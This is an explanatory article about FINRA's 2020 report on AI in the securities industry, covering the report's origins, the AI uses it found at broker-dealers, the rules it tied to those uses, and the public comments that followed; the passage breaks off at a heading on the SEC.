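# FINRA's 2020 report "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Securities Industry"

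## How the report was made and what AI use it found, 2018 to June 2020

FINRA's *Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Securities Industry* is a 20-page study of how US broker-dealers used AI and which existing rules were relevant to that use. A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers (as broker) or for its own account (as dealer). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees these firms. It released the report on 10 June 2020 and asked the public to comment, but the report created no rules. The report predates the widespread use of chatbots built on large language models, though FINRA's *GenAI*, a later page on AI that produces text and other content, still lists it as a resource.

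### FINRA and the force of its documents

FINRA is a private, not-for-profit membership organisation. According to its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026), federal law makes it responsible for supervising its member firms, but it is not part of the government, and its funding comes mainly from fees, including those the firms pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA's work. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, enforces its own rules and the federal securities laws, and registers the people who work for broker-dealers. FINRA (2026) counted 639,723 registered representatives in 2025, who are licensed to deal with customers on a broker-dealer's behalf.

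A FINRA rule binds the member firms it covers, and making one is slow. As FINRA describes the process, staff draft a proposal and take it to advisory committees and then to the board. The board may authorise a Regulatory Notice asking for comments, usually for one to two months, or send the proposal straight to the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, typically for 21 days of comment, and generally has up to 240 days from publication to approve or reject it. In limited cases, a change can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to consider suspending it. After approval, FINRA issues a Regulatory Notice with the rule's text and the date it takes effect.

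FINRA also uses Regulatory Notices to explain existing rules or remind firms how they apply. Its policy agenda lists this guidance separately from rulemaking. A notice that explains a rule cannot change it, and if the two seem to differ, the rule's wording prevails.

The 2020 report has even less authority. In its first note, FINRA stated that the paper expressed no legal position, created no new requirements and gave no relief from existing ones. FINRA also declined to endorse the AI tools it described or to vouch that they worked. A firm therefore could not violate the report. Ignoring it might still have been unwise, since FINRA also examines firms, and a compliance officer could learn from it which parts of an AI project FINRA's staff thought risky.

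### From the 2018 Special Notice to the 2020 report

The report grew out of a wider effort by FINRA to keep up with financial technology. In June 2017 FINRA began its Innovation Outreach Initiative, a programme of talks with the industry. Over the following year it held round tables in San Francisco, Dallas and New York, where AI was one of several topics. Participants asked FINRA to put its questions to the public, and it did so in *Financial Technology Innovation*, a Special Notice dated 30 July 2018, with comments due by 12 October.

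FINRA raised three specific subjects in the notice: services that show a customer's accounts at many institutions in one place, the supervision of AI, and a rulebook that computers could read. On AI, it had seen growing interest in tools for money-laundering checks, trading, data management and customer service, and it wrote that firms were "grappling with" how such tools fitted the rules. FINRA's main supervision rule requires a firm to maintain a system for supervising its "associated persons", meaning its people. It was much less settled how a firm should do this when a program makes the decision or does most of the analysis behind it.

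FINRA asked firms what they used AI for, whether they governed AI tools differently from other software, and how they checked quality during development. It asked where the existing framework was hardest to adapt, and whether supervisory duties became difficult to carry out when a decision relied on AI. It also invited suggestions for clarifying or adapting its own rules, but noted that some of them must conform to statutes or SEC rules and that any change to a FINRA rule needs the SEC's approval.

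FINRA (2018) lists 17 commenters, including the brokerage firms Fidelity Investments and Credit Suisse Securities, the trade association SIFMA, and several technology companies. FINRA wrote in the introduction to the 2020 report that commenters had recommended a broad review of AI in the industry, covering its applications, the problems those applications raised, and how firms addressed them. The 17 cannot all have recommended this, because some did not discuss the supervision of AI. The Insured Retirement Institute, for example, wrote only about account aggregation and the machine-readable rulebook.

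FINRA gave the review to its Office of Financial Innovation, headed by Haimera Workie. Regulation Innovation's *A New World for Broker-Dealers* (2020), which introduces an interview with Workie, dates the office's formal start to 2019. The office met with over two dozen market participants, including broker-dealers, academics, technology vendors and service providers. The 2020 report says the office had been in dialogue with the industry "over the past year", but Workie described a two-year study in *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post for the day of the report's release. The longer period makes sense if it begins with the Special Notice.

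These conversations are the main evidence for everything that follows. The "over two dozen" participants were a small group compared with FINRA's membership of thousands of firms, and some were not broker-dealers. FINRA did not publish a count of firms for any use. It referred to "some firms" or "many" participants, and often listed tools already in use alongside tools that firms were still exploring. Vendors had a reason to describe their products favourably, and a firm proud of its AI work is more likely to want to discuss AI with a regulator than a firm that has none. The conversations were a reasonable way to find out what kinds of tools existed and what worried the people who used them, but they could not show how common any tool was or how well it performed.

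### What counted as AI

FINRA defined AI broadly, as the use of technology for tasks that resemble human cognitive function. In the 2018 notice, it had used a similar description from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and had said that AI had no universally agreed definition.

FINRA used AI as an umbrella term that included machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance, and deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple calculating units. The term also covered natural language processing, which handles written or spoken language, and computer vision, which handles images.

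The report left out basic robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of steps, such as copying figures from one system to another, without learning. In its questions to firms two years earlier, FINRA had named these tools and chatbots as examples of AI. The narrower scope was sensible, since a script that moves figures between systems raises few of the problems of a model whose workings nobody can fully trace. But the category was still very wide, covering both price-prediction models and programs that sort email, which have little else in common. Workie advised firms to find out which specific technology a tool used before judging its benefits and challenges.

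### Communications with customers

The most visible tools were virtual assistants, programs that answer customers in text or speech. Firms told FINRA that these handled basic requests about account balances, portfolio holdings, market data, address changes and forgotten passwords. Some also accepted trade orders within set limits.

If an assistant misunderstands an order, the customer may own the wrong shares, bought at a price that has since moved, whereas a customer whose question about a balance is misunderstood can ask again. A limit on such orders caps the damage but does not prevent the error.

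Firms also used AI to sort incoming email by features such as the sender, subject line and content, so that routine questions could get an automatic reply and staff could turn to the rest. Other AI tools used what a firm knew about its customers to pick out those who might want a certain research report, piece of news or service, which the firm then sent them.

FINRA's concerns here were customer authentication, data privacy, cybersecurity and recordkeeping. An assistant must verify a customer's identity before disclosing a balance. Targeted outreach depends on collecting personal information, which the firm then has to protect. A customer's conversation with a program is also a communication with the firm, so the firm's ordinary recordkeeping duties still apply.

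The 2020 assistants handled only a short list of tasks. By July 2025, FINRA (2025) counted chatbots, virtual assistants and voice interfaces among the common uses of generative AI at its member firms.

### Investment processes

In this area, AI mostly assisted people. Firms were exploring tools that gave the registered representative handling an account a fuller profile of the customer. The profile might combine assets, spending patterns, debts, past communications and even activity on social media or the firm's website. The representative could use it to judge what the customer might want or need. Other tools selected research for a particular customer.

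Firms were far more cautious about AI that bypassed the representative and gave investment advice or recommendations directly to retail customers. They told FINRA they had legal, regulatory and reputational concerns. This is one of the more believable findings in the report, because firms and vendors had good reason to present themselves to a regulator as innovative, yet here they reported holding back. They may also have been saying what they thought FINRA wanted to hear.

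For portfolio management, firms used AI to look for new patterns and predict price movements. Some of the data was unusual, such as satellite images, which can serve as a proxy for economic activity. A count of cars outside a chain's shops gives a rough idea of sales before the company publishes any figures. In trading, firms used AI to divide large trades among accounts and to route orders, which means choosing where to send an order so that it gets a good price quickly.

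For these uses, FINRA warned about models that act on their own in market conditions that their training data did not contain, such as extreme volatility, a natural disaster, a pandemic or a political upheaval. The models' predictions may then stop being reliable, and a system that trades on them without waiting for a person may trade badly and fast. FINRA published the report about three months after the first shock of COVID-19 had thrown markets into turmoil. Its 2018 notice had already repeated its 2015 warning that algorithmic trading strategies could harm the stability of markets and firms. Machine learning added a further difficulty, because a person may not be able to tell from reading the program how it will behave in an unfamiliar market.

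### Operations

The report listed more uses of AI in operations, which customers don't see, than in any other area. The best example is the surveillance of staff communications. Traditional systems search messages for listed words and phrases, so they flag innocent messages that contain a listed word and miss messages about misconduct that avoid it. Firms told FINRA about AI tools that also took account of tone, slang and code words. Such tools could also examine text, speech and other data together to look for unusual patterns across traders, representatives and customers.

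Participants said that this could greatly reduce false alarms and leave compliance staff more time for the remaining alerts. *AI in RegTech* (2018), a Chartis Research study with IBM that FINRA used as a source, gives some reason for doubt. It looked at technology for risk and compliance and found that the use of AI against financial crime had reached a plateau. Chartis judged that this use of AI had largely failed to live up to its early promise, and that users were still trying to work out how to make it reduce false positives. Both accounts may be true, since Chartis was summarising results across financial institutions and FINRA's participants were talking about what the tools could do. FINRA offered no measurements of how much the tools reduced false alarms.

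Firms used the same techniques to verify customers' identities and to detect money laundering and other financial crime. Some firms also used AI to review new rules, enforcement actions and similar material, and to work out what they had to change in their compliance programmes. FINRA had a direct interest in this last use because it was planning a machine-readable rulebook. When it consulted on that plan in 2018, it asked whether firms might rely too much on the output and leave too little of the analysis to people.

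Other tools forecast how much cash a firm would need during the day and when demand would peak. Firms also used AI to assess the risk that a borrower or trading partner would fail to pay, and FINRA noted the danger of bias in this use. If the data behind a credit score reflect past unfairness, a model trained on them can reproduce it, and the score may discriminate even if the firm doesn't intend it to. Firms were also using AI in cybersecurity and to review documents such as contracts, where a program can pull out the relevant terms faster than a person can.

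Much of this work posed less immediate danger to investors than an autonomous trading system would. A poor forecast of cash needs mainly hurts the firm, but a surveillance tool that misses misconduct leaves customers exposed while the firm believes its monitoring works. FINRA connected all these uses to duties that existed before the tools, including supervision and model testing.

### The outside surveys

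FINRA's own meetings produced no numbers, so it used numbers from surveys by others. None of those surveys measured AI use at American broker-dealers.

The most prominent figure in the 2020 report is in its opening paragraph, which states that 77% of survey respondents expected AI to be of high or very high importance to their businesses within two years. The figure comes from *A Global AI in Financial Services Survey* by Ryll, Barton and colleagues, a project of the University of Cambridge and the World Economic Forum, with support from the accounting firm EY and the fund manager Invesco. The survey covered 151 respondents in 33 countries in mid-2019. FINRA introduced the figure as the view of "executives at financial institutions", but 54% of the sample were fintechs, for which AI is often the product. The 77% is also a forecast, and at the time of the survey only 16% of respondents were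 using AI in all five business areas covered, although 56% used it in risk management. In an accompanying note, FINRA cited a 2019 survey by the consultancy PwC, in which half of the financial executives expected AI to increase revenue and profits.

A second figure, that about 70% of respondents used AI in risk and compliance, does describe actual use. It comes from the Chartis Research survey mentioned above, although FINRA's text refers to an April 2018 study, which was an earlier publication by Chartis and IBM. Chartis surveyed 73 people and interviewed another 28. Most of those surveyed worked at banks and insurers, and 47% worked at institutions headquartered in Europe. Only 29%, or about 21 people, were based in the United States or Canada. Just over half came from institutions with assets above $100 billion, so the figure is a poor guide to AI use at small brokerages.

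Respondents could also count as "using AI" if they used it only a little. When Chartis asked about particular techniques, 29% of respondents said they used machine learning extensively or as a core component, and another 30% said they made limited use of it. IBM, the research partner, was selling risk and compliance software at the time. That doesn't make the answers false, but a company selling such tools benefits if potential customers believe that most of their peers already use them.

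The third figure, on cybersecurity, comes from Capgemini's *AI in Cybersecurity* (2019), in which 69% of organisations believed that they would be unable to respond to critical threats without AI. Capgemini, a consultancy that also sells technology services, had surveyed 850 senior executives in ten countries and seven sectors. The sectors included banking, insurance, car making, retail and utilities, but securities was not a separate sector. The 69% measures how necessary executives thought AI was, but only one organisation in five had used it for cybersecurity before 2019. In answer to a separate question about obstacles, 69% of those surveyed said they struggled to get from a successful trial to full deployment.

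## The duties the report connected to AI, June 2020

FINRA devoted the third part of the 2020 report, *Key Challenges and Regulatory Considerations*, to what a firm should think about before adopting AI. It covered model risk management, data governance, customer privacy and supervisory control systems at length, and cybersecurity, vendors, records and the workforce more briefly. A law firm's article, *The Use of AI in the Securities Industry* (2024), calls the report a "comprehensive roadmap", although FINRA wrote that its list was not exhaustive and that firms should make their own assessments.

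In the report, FINRA used "requires" for duties that already existed under a rule, and it could discipline a firm for neglecting them. It used "may wish to consider" for advice, some of which came from the firms it had met. Most of the practical detail is advice, and the rules behind it are broad.

### Model risk management

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter to banks numbered SR 11-7, said that a model can do harm because it contains errors or because people use a sound model for a job it does not fit. FINRA took its definition of model validation from this letter, which defined it as checking that a model performs as expected, in line with its design and business use. The letter also called for some independence, so that the people who validate a model are generally not the people who built it or want to use it.

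FINRA suggested that reviewers of machine learning models check the input data for bias and the algorithm for errors, and check whether parameters such as risk thresholds are right and whether anyone can explain the output. It also suggested testing models before and after launch, with new data and in stressed scenarios such as unprecedented market conditions. A model that keeps learning needs repeated testing because its behavior may change after it passes.

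A firm that is replacing a model can run the old and new versions side by side, have staff examine the cases where they disagree, and retire the old one only after thoroughly validating the new one. FINRA also advised firms to keep a detailed inventory of their AI models, including any risk ratings, so that they can match the monitoring to the risk.

FINRA also recommended performance benchmarks, such as the number of false negatives. In the surveillance of staff messages, a false negative is a message about misconduct that the tool fails to flag. False alarms are easy to count because staff look at the alerts, but a firm that counts only false alarms can improve its figures by flagging fewer messages. Misses are harder to count because nobody reads the messages that raised no alert, so a firm would need people to read a random sample of them.

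SR 11-7 was never addressed to broker-dealers, and it no longer applies to banks either. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, dated 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is looser. The 2011 letter called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the timing now varies with the model, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance. The new text also excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, gave its examiners a separate framework for these tools, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the agency's new term for AI. A broker-dealer that borrows its methods from bank regulators, as FINRA did in 2020, therefore has to use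 one document for a price-prediction model and another for a chatbot.

### Black boxes and explainability

A "black box" is a model whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are difficult or impossible to explain. Firms told FINRA that the industry was unlikely to put such models into operation in the near term, although explainability was already a problem in some advanced applications. By 2025, however, firms were using chatbots built on large language models, which are largely black boxes.

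This part of the report is based on Rule 3110, FINRA's main supervision rule, which requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. FINRA wrote that the rule applies to all of a firm's business, whatever technology the firm uses, and later applied it to generative AI.

It is less clear how much explanation Rule 3110 requires. A supervisor who cannot tell how a tool reached its output will struggle to judge whether the firm may lawfully act on it, but FINRA did not write that the rule requires explainable models. It wrote that firms "seek to understand" how their applications work, which describes a practice rather than a requirement. It also wrote of an "appropriate level" of explainability, which it considered especially important where a model makes decisions by itself. Commenters soon objected that explainability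 was hard to define.

Firms described to FINRA a test in which they isolate or remove a single input to see whether the output changes. For example, if income should strongly affect a model's scores for borrowers but removing it barely changes them, the model may not be using income properly. FINRA was right to write "may", because other inputs, such as rent and postcode, carry much of the same information as income. The scores might therefore hold steady even though income matters. Testers can remove related inputs together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs.

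FINRA also suggested that developers and users write a summary of a model's main inputs and the rationale for its outputs, which the firm's validation team or outsiders could then test. It warned against "ex-post rationalization", which means explaining a model after the fact by correlations that may not be causal. If a model sold airline shares shortly before they fell, and its data included fuel prices, it is easy to attribute the sale to fuel prices even though they may have had nothing to do with it. The written summary can have the same fault, so it is more trustworthy if the writer states which inputs should matter before seeing the test results.

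FINRA suggested human review of model outputs as a safeguard in addition to explanation. The vast majority of participants reported that their machine-learning tools helped people make decisions and did not act alone. Such review protects customers only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to challenge the outputs. For models that do act alone, FINRA suggested thresholds and guardrails, such as the limits on trade orders that some firms had built into their experiments. Such limits are especially useful because they work even when nobody understands the model.

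### Data governance

According to FINRA, a model's data can be biased in two ways. The data may leave out relevant information or include only a skewed part of it, as when a trading model is trained only on calm years. The data may also carry demographic bias from past practices, a danger FINRA had noted in credit scoring. Data scientists can also introduce bias by accident when they choose which fields a model will use. Complete, current and accurate data help reduce skew, but they do not remove demographic bias, because they may accurately record past unfairness.

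Some firms looked for bias by adjusting or removing inputs and watching the output, much as they did to test explainability. FINRA also mentioned testing with proxies in place of demographic data. It suggested that people from different parts of the firm review the data and results, that everyone who develops or tests a model be trained on bias, and that firms consider open-source tools for detecting bias. It cited reports that more diverse teams may be better at spotting it.

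FINRA connected all this to Rule 2010, under which firms must observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade". The rule covers how a firm conducts its business, including conduct that results from AI. It provides little basis for a testing programme because it does not define bias or specify how large a difference between groups is too large. A firm could infer that using a discriminatory tool might breach the rule, but not how much testing would be enough.

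FINRA also advised firms to verify data from outside sources, especially open-source platforms and social media, where deepfakes and manipulation were spreading. Many firms were moving data from separate departments into central stores called data lakes, which make data more consistent but put a lot of sensitive material in one place. FINRA considered tested access controls and encryption of sensitive data critical, and suggested that firms measure how well their data governance works.

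### Customer privacy

AI tools can gather far more about a customer than a brokerage needs to run an account. FINRA's examples included biometrics, location and recordings of conversations, as well as the online activity used to build customer profiles. It advised firms to consider privacy in a model's outputs as well as its inputs. For example, a model that analyses spending might indicate a divorce that the customer never mentioned to the firm.

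The main rule on customer privacy is the SEC's Regulation S-P, which requires broker-dealers to have written policies and procedures for protecting customer information and records. FINRA reminded firms that these policies and procedures must keep up with changes in technology, and that firms should notify customers about how they share information. The SEC's Regulation S-ID requires firms that offer or maintain certain customer accounts to have a written programme against identity theft.

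On these duties, FINRA asked whether customers had given the appropriate consents to the collection and tracking of their information, including information from outside vendors, and whether each use of the data was authorised. For example, a customer who agrees to a voice recording as proof of identity has not thereby agreed to let the firm train a sales tool on it. FINRA also asked whether firms had updated access rights when they created shared databases, and whether they had masked sensitive data where necessary and protected it as it passed from one AI application to another.

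The SEC strengthened Regulation S-P in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Reminder* (2026) explains that the amendments require firms to have an incident response programme, procedures to notify customers of certain data breaches within 30 days, and oversight of their service providers. Sidley's *U.S. SEC Regulation S-P* (2026) gives the compliance dates, both now past, as 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones. Identity theft programmes are also still subject to enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) includes a settlement with an investment adviser involving violations in this area.

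### Supervisory control systems

Rule 3110 requires a firm to have written supervisory procedures, and Rule 3120 requires it to test them and report the results to senior management each year. FINRA wrote that firms adopting AI should update and test these procedures. For example, procedures that describe an employee searching emails for suspicious phrases are out of date if a program now does the searching.

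FINRA suggested that a group of business, technology, information security, compliance, legal and risk staff oversee the development, testing and introduction of AI tools. It had earlier given similar advice about algorithmic trading. The case for such a group is that no single department sees the whole risk. An engineer may not realise that a chat with a customer is a business record, and a compliance officer may not know that a model retrains itself every night.

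Rule 4370 requires firms to have a written business continuity plan, with procedures reasonably designed to let them meet their obligations to customers and trading partners during an emergency or significant disruption. FINRA suggested back-up plans for AI applications, so that another process can take over if a tool fails.

FINRA already required people at a firm who designed, developed or significantly modified algorithmic trading strategies to register, and certain back-office staff to qualify as Operations Professionals. Data scientists were taking on roles in trading and portfolio management, so firms had to check whether they now needed a licence.

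FINRA then discussed three activities. For trading, it listed rules that still applied to AI strategies, including the SEC's Market Access Rule, which requires risk controls on orders before they reach an exchange, and Regulation SHO, which governs short selling. For cash and liquidity management, it warned that models might recommend too much borrowing or produce unsound advice in a crisis, and advised firms to build in risk thresholds. For investment advice, it cited Regulation Best Interest, which requires broker-dealers to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a security or an investment strategy. Firms had to comply with it from 30 June 2020, less than three weeks after the report came out.

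### Vendors, records, cybersecurity and staff

Many firms buy their AI tools, but a firm that outsources a function remains responsible for complying with the rules. This can be difficult when the vendor keeps the model secret. Bank regulators face the same problem. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its current guidance that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but it still considers it important to validate the product and keep checking whether the results are accurate.

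FINRA directed firms to the Rule 4510 series, its requirements for books and records, which work alongside the SEC's recordkeeping rules. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC is considering changes to its recordkeeping requirements for broker-dealers. FINRA also advised firms to make cybersecurity part of how they evaluate, develop and test an AI application, and to think about the skills and training their staff would need.

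### A hypothetical assistant that takes orders

In an invented example, a broker-dealer wants to let customers place orders by typing or speaking to a virtual assistant. It allows orders of up to $2,000 each and expects 10,000 a month.

Model risk management would start with how the assistant could fail. "Sell half my Apple and buy Ford" could mean half the shares or half of an earlier order. The firm could first run the assistant in parallel with staff, who would still place the orders, and compare the results. Testers could delete the word "sell" from a message. If the assistant still produces a sell order, it is relying on something else, perhaps the customer's past trades. The firm would also test the assistant under market panic conditions, with hurried messages at ten times the usual volume.

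Suppose the assistant misreads 0.5% of orders, or 50 a month, worth at most $100,000. If each of those positions loses 3% before somebody corrects it, the cost is at most $3,000. The $2,000 limit on each order makes ordinary errors bearable, but it gives much less protection against a fault that affects every order, since 10,000 orders would come to $20 million. The firm would therefore want a second limit, on the total the assistant can trade before a person steps in. It would also give the assistant a high risk rating in its inventory, even if the software is simple. The OCC (2026) gives bank examiners a similar example, in which a simple agent that can initiate transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

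As part of data governance, the firm would ask whose messages the assistant had learned from. An overall error rate of 0.5% could combine a rate of 0.3% for nine-tenths of the orders with 2.3% for the remaining tenth, which might come from customers whose accents were rare in the training data. That tenth would account for 23 of the 50 errors. The overall rate would hide this gap. Rule 2010 gives the firm a reason to check for it but does not specify how large a gap is unacceptable.

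A firm that takes spoken orders would need suitable consent before using a customer's voice to verify identity, and would have to decide separately whether to use the recordings for anything else. Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rule, would cover the protection of the recordings, including any that a vendor holds. The firm's identity theft programme under Regulation S-ID should allow for a thief who clones a customer's voice, so a request from an unfamiliar device might require a second form of identification.

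The firm's written procedures would name the people who review a sample of orders, and the governance group would have to approve any increase in the limits. A confirmation screen would catch many mistakes, but a customer's confirmation does not count as supervision by the firm. Customers also need a telephone line or an ordinary order form in case the system fails. Staff who build an assistant that only passes on orders may not need to register as designers of a trading strategy, but that could change if the assistant begins to decide when or how to trade. Customers will also ask the assistant whether they should sell. An answer that amounts to a recommendation would fall under Regulation Best Interest, so the firm would have to test how the assistant handles such questions.

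If a customer complains six months later that the assistant sold the wrong shares, the firm will need records of the customer's words, the order the assistant generated from them, the confirmation, and the time of each. The firm would also be wise to record which version of the model was running. If it has retrained the assistant since then, rerunning the same message will not show how the earlier version processed it.

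## Comments on the report and the years that followed, 2020 to 2023

FINRA invited comments on the report by 31 August 2020, including on where new guidance or changes to its rules might help firms adopt AI while protecting investors and markets. FINRA's *Request for Comments* (2020) lists seven comments, compared with 17 on the 2018 notice. The last came from the trade association SIFMA, three days after the deadline.

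Four of the companies that commented sold services to financial firms. Lab49 was a technology consultancy for capital markets, Eventus Systems sold software that monitors trading, VoxSmart sold software that monitors communications, and Proofpoint stored and monitored firms' messages. EquBot, a start-up, had built an AI system for choosing investments. The two individuals who commented, Frank Wolf and Lisa Miller, were FINRA arbitrators. No investor group commented, and no brokerage did so in its own name, although SIFMA represented many brokerages and Proofpoint wrote jointly with a council of its broker-dealer customers.

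### SIFMA's case against new guidance

In SIFMA's *Response to Request for Comments on FINRA Report* (2020), associate general counsel Melissa MacGregor praised the report but told FINRA that no new rules or guidance were necessary. She argued that firms already had to comply with many overlapping laws on matters such as privacy, data storage and cybersecurity, some of them flexible enough to cover new tools. FINRA would have to find a gap in these laws before adding to them, and SIFMA wrote that "no such gap is apparent".

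SIFMA also argued that AI tools differ too much for general guidance to be useful, and that guidance often becomes required practice even where it does not fit. It wrote that firms understood their own tools best and had financial, legal and reputational reasons to control the risks. If FINRA did act, SIFMA said, it should name the harms it wanted to prevent and let firms choose how to prevent them.

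The point about hardening is persuasive, because FINRA also examines the firms that read its guidance. The argument from incentives is weaker, because a firm loses its own money when its trading model fails but can make money from a tool that encourages customers to trade too often.

SIFMA proposed a sliding scale for explainability, on which the need to explain a model rises with the risk of using it. A chatbot that helps customers navigate a website poses almost no material risk, so a detailed explanation matters little. A chatbot that processes orders or advises on investments needs much more explanation. The scale is sensible, but it depends on the firm knowing what people will use the chatbot for. A customer may ask the website guide which fund to choose for retirement, and a bad answer could do far more harm than a wrong link. The firm then has to stop the chatbot from answering such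 questions or treat it as a riskier tool.

SIFMA similarly wanted FINRA to focus on discriminatory outcomes and not supervise every flaw in the input data. It argued that all data are imperfect and that testing them for every minor application would be a burden. But a firm that waits for real outcomes learns of discrimination only after it has harmed customers, so it would still need to test its riskier tools before launch.

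SIFMA's letter is harder to follow on record-keeping and supervision. After arguing against guidance, SIFMA asked FINRA to clarify how its existing rules apply to AI, which FINRA usually does through guidance. SIFMA wrote that the variety of AI tools made traditional record-keeping requirements "extremely difficult to apply", and it was particularly concerned about communications between people and AI systems or between two AI systems. It also wanted FINRA to work with firms on the proper scope of Rule 2010 (standards of conduct) and Rule 3110 (supervision).

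The two positions are consistent only if a "gap" means an activity that no rule covers. SIFMA may have been right that there were few such gaps, but a rule can cover an activity and still leave a firm unsure what to do. SIFMA also wanted FINRA to adapt these duties so that they applied to AI "if and as appropriate", without an "overwhelming compliance burden". In effect, it opposed guidance that would add to firms' duties and welcomed guidance that would limit them. That is normal for a trade association, but it makes the letter poor evidence that the rules were clear.

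### The companies that wanted guidance

Proofpoint's *Commentary on FINRA Paper, Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Securities Industry* (2020) gave the best example of an unclear rule. During the pandemic FINRA had told firms that they generally did not have to record video calls with customers, but had to keep any chat messages or slides from those calls. Proofpoint asked what happens when AI turns a phone call into text. If the transcript counts as a written communication, the firm may have to keep and supervise it. A firm that transcribes calls to monitor its staff better would then take on a duty that a less careful firm avoids. Knowing that existing rules cover AI does not help such a firm unless it also knows what those rules require.

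Proofpoint also asked how firms should validate surveillance models that nobody can fully explain. It suggested giving the same messages to human reviewers and the model and comparing the results, and it wanted FINRA to specify the sample size and the contents of a validation report. Sample size matters because, according to Proofpoint's customers, 99.5% of the messages that surveillance systems flag are innocent. A random sample of 1,000 flagged messages would contain about five violations. If the model catches four of the five, its true miss rate could plausibly be 5% or 50%. To test the model on 100 violations, a firm would need people to review about 20,000 flagged messages.

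Proofpoint sold archiving, and some of its other ideas suited its own business. FINRA had warned in the report that trading models might learn from each other and begin to collude or move as a herd. Proofpoint replied that surveillance models could benefit from learning together, using a shared archive of many firms' messages. Such an archive might well improve the models, but it would also put many confidential messages in one place.

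The consultancy Lab49 took the opposite view to SIFMA, telling FINRA in *A Capability Model for AI* (2020) that guidance was "required". Six weeks later, in *AI in the Securities Industry*, the letter's signatories, Attrill, Durham and colleagues (2020), named five areas where guidance was "most needed": risk management, explainability, data origin, data quality, and "semantic models", meaning shared formal definitions that let different systems interpret data in the same way.

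The most useful part of Lab49's letter distinguishes global explanations from local ones. A global explanation covers how a firm built and tested a model, and is mainly for managers and compliance staff. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as a recommendation to one customer. A customer who wants to know why a firm recommended a particular bond will learn little from how it trained the model. Lab49 also acknowledged that detailed explanations could reveal trade secrets or help people trick a model. It ended the letter by offering to help, and it stood to gain if firms needed advice on new guidance.

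Eventus Systems and VoxSmart's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Securities Industry* (2020) supported FINRA's decision to connect data governance to Rule 2010. The companies also asked FINRA to set out best practices for testing models on past data, correcting bad data and handling failures. They wanted controls matched to how opaque a model is, and suggested that FINRA work with organisations such as OpenAI.

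Schifano, who signed the letter for Eventus, wrote in a separate article that FINRA's reference to Rule 2010 meant a firm's data should be complete, accurate and fit for purpose. He thought the reference put broker-dealers "on notice" while best practices were still developing. He read a lot into such a general rule. SIFMA and Eventus both wanted FINRA to say more about what Rule 2010 requires, but SIFMA hoped for limits, while Eventus hoped for standards that its customers could meet by buying software.

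They also disagreed with EquBot about what would help small firms. Amador (2020), in *Comments on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Securities Industry*, wrote that he and his partner had cheaply built a system that would have cost several million dollars at Intel a few years earlier. He feared that "aggressive regulatory hurdles" would give the advantage back to large institutions. Eventus and VoxSmart argued that guidance would make it easier for small and mid-sized broker-dealers to adopt AI. Amador makes a strong case against costly new requirements, but a clear answer to a question like Proofpoint's would save a small firm from paying a lawyer for an uncertain one.

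### The two arbitrators

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Securities Industry*, Wolf (2020) recommended that FINRA issue ethics guidelines rather than binding standards, because people disagree too much about ethics for a regulator to enforce it. He also proposed a voluntary body, modelled on the International Organization for Standardization, whose members would commit to AI results that they could prove. But he thought some requirements were suitable for a rule, such as a requirement to prove that analyses of people's biometric behaviour work before firms use them.

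Wolf complained that the report seemed to represent only the views of broker-dealers' management. That was not quite fair, since FINRA had also spoken to academics and vendors, but it did not list customers among the groups it consulted. Wolf also doubted that salespeople could be expected to understand AI decisions when the technology could not produce an explanation for them, which is a difficulty for firms that rely on human review as a safeguard.

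*AI and FINRA* (Miller, 2020) is only a few lines long. Miller wanted it to be clear who is responsible when professionals use AI, and pointed out that historical data often carry historical bias, which the industry was trying to eradicate. She was the only commenter to state plainly that AI would need new ethics rules, though she did not propose any.

### What FINRA did next

SIFMA had expected FINRA to update the report after reading the comments, and suggested a second round of comment. FINRA's page for the comment request shows no formal response.

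FINRA did discuss the comments in public, at an online AI conference on 9 November 2020. The programme from FINRA (2020) lists comments on the report among the subjects of the first session. Haimera Workie, whose office had written the report, was to moderate a panel that included MacGregor of SIFMA and Mona Vernon of Fidelity. Other sessions covered market surveillance and the work of other regulators, and the next day FINRA offered firms and vendors individual appointments with staff. FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Virtual Conference* (2020) offers recordings only to member firms and graduates of a FINRA compliance programme, so most outsiders cannot check what FINRA told the panel.

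FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-29* (2021), dated 13 August, reminded firms that they must supervise work they give to vendors, a subject the 2020 report had covered briefly. FINRA noted that firms increasingly used vendors to help supervise trading and customer communications, services that Eventus and Proofpoint sold. It suggested that firms ask how they learn about changes to a vendor's software, whether they test those changes, and whether the contract requires the vendor to warn them. The notice's main text does not mention AI, but these questions matter for a firm that uses a vendor's AI model because an update can change the model's outputs without any action by the firm.

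The notice created no new requirements, but it described cases in which FINRA had disciplined firms under Rules 2010 and 3110. Some of these firms had not properly overseen a vendor's changes to software that automatically rebalanced customers' accounts, and the resulting errors included extra fees for customers. These cases support SIFMA's claim that the existing rules already covered new technology. They also show a drawback of relying on broad rules, since a firm may learn what counts as reasonable supervision only when FINRA disciplines it. FINRA later took the same approach to generative AI in Regulatory Notice 24-09, which reminded firms of their existing duties.

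### The SEC's different course

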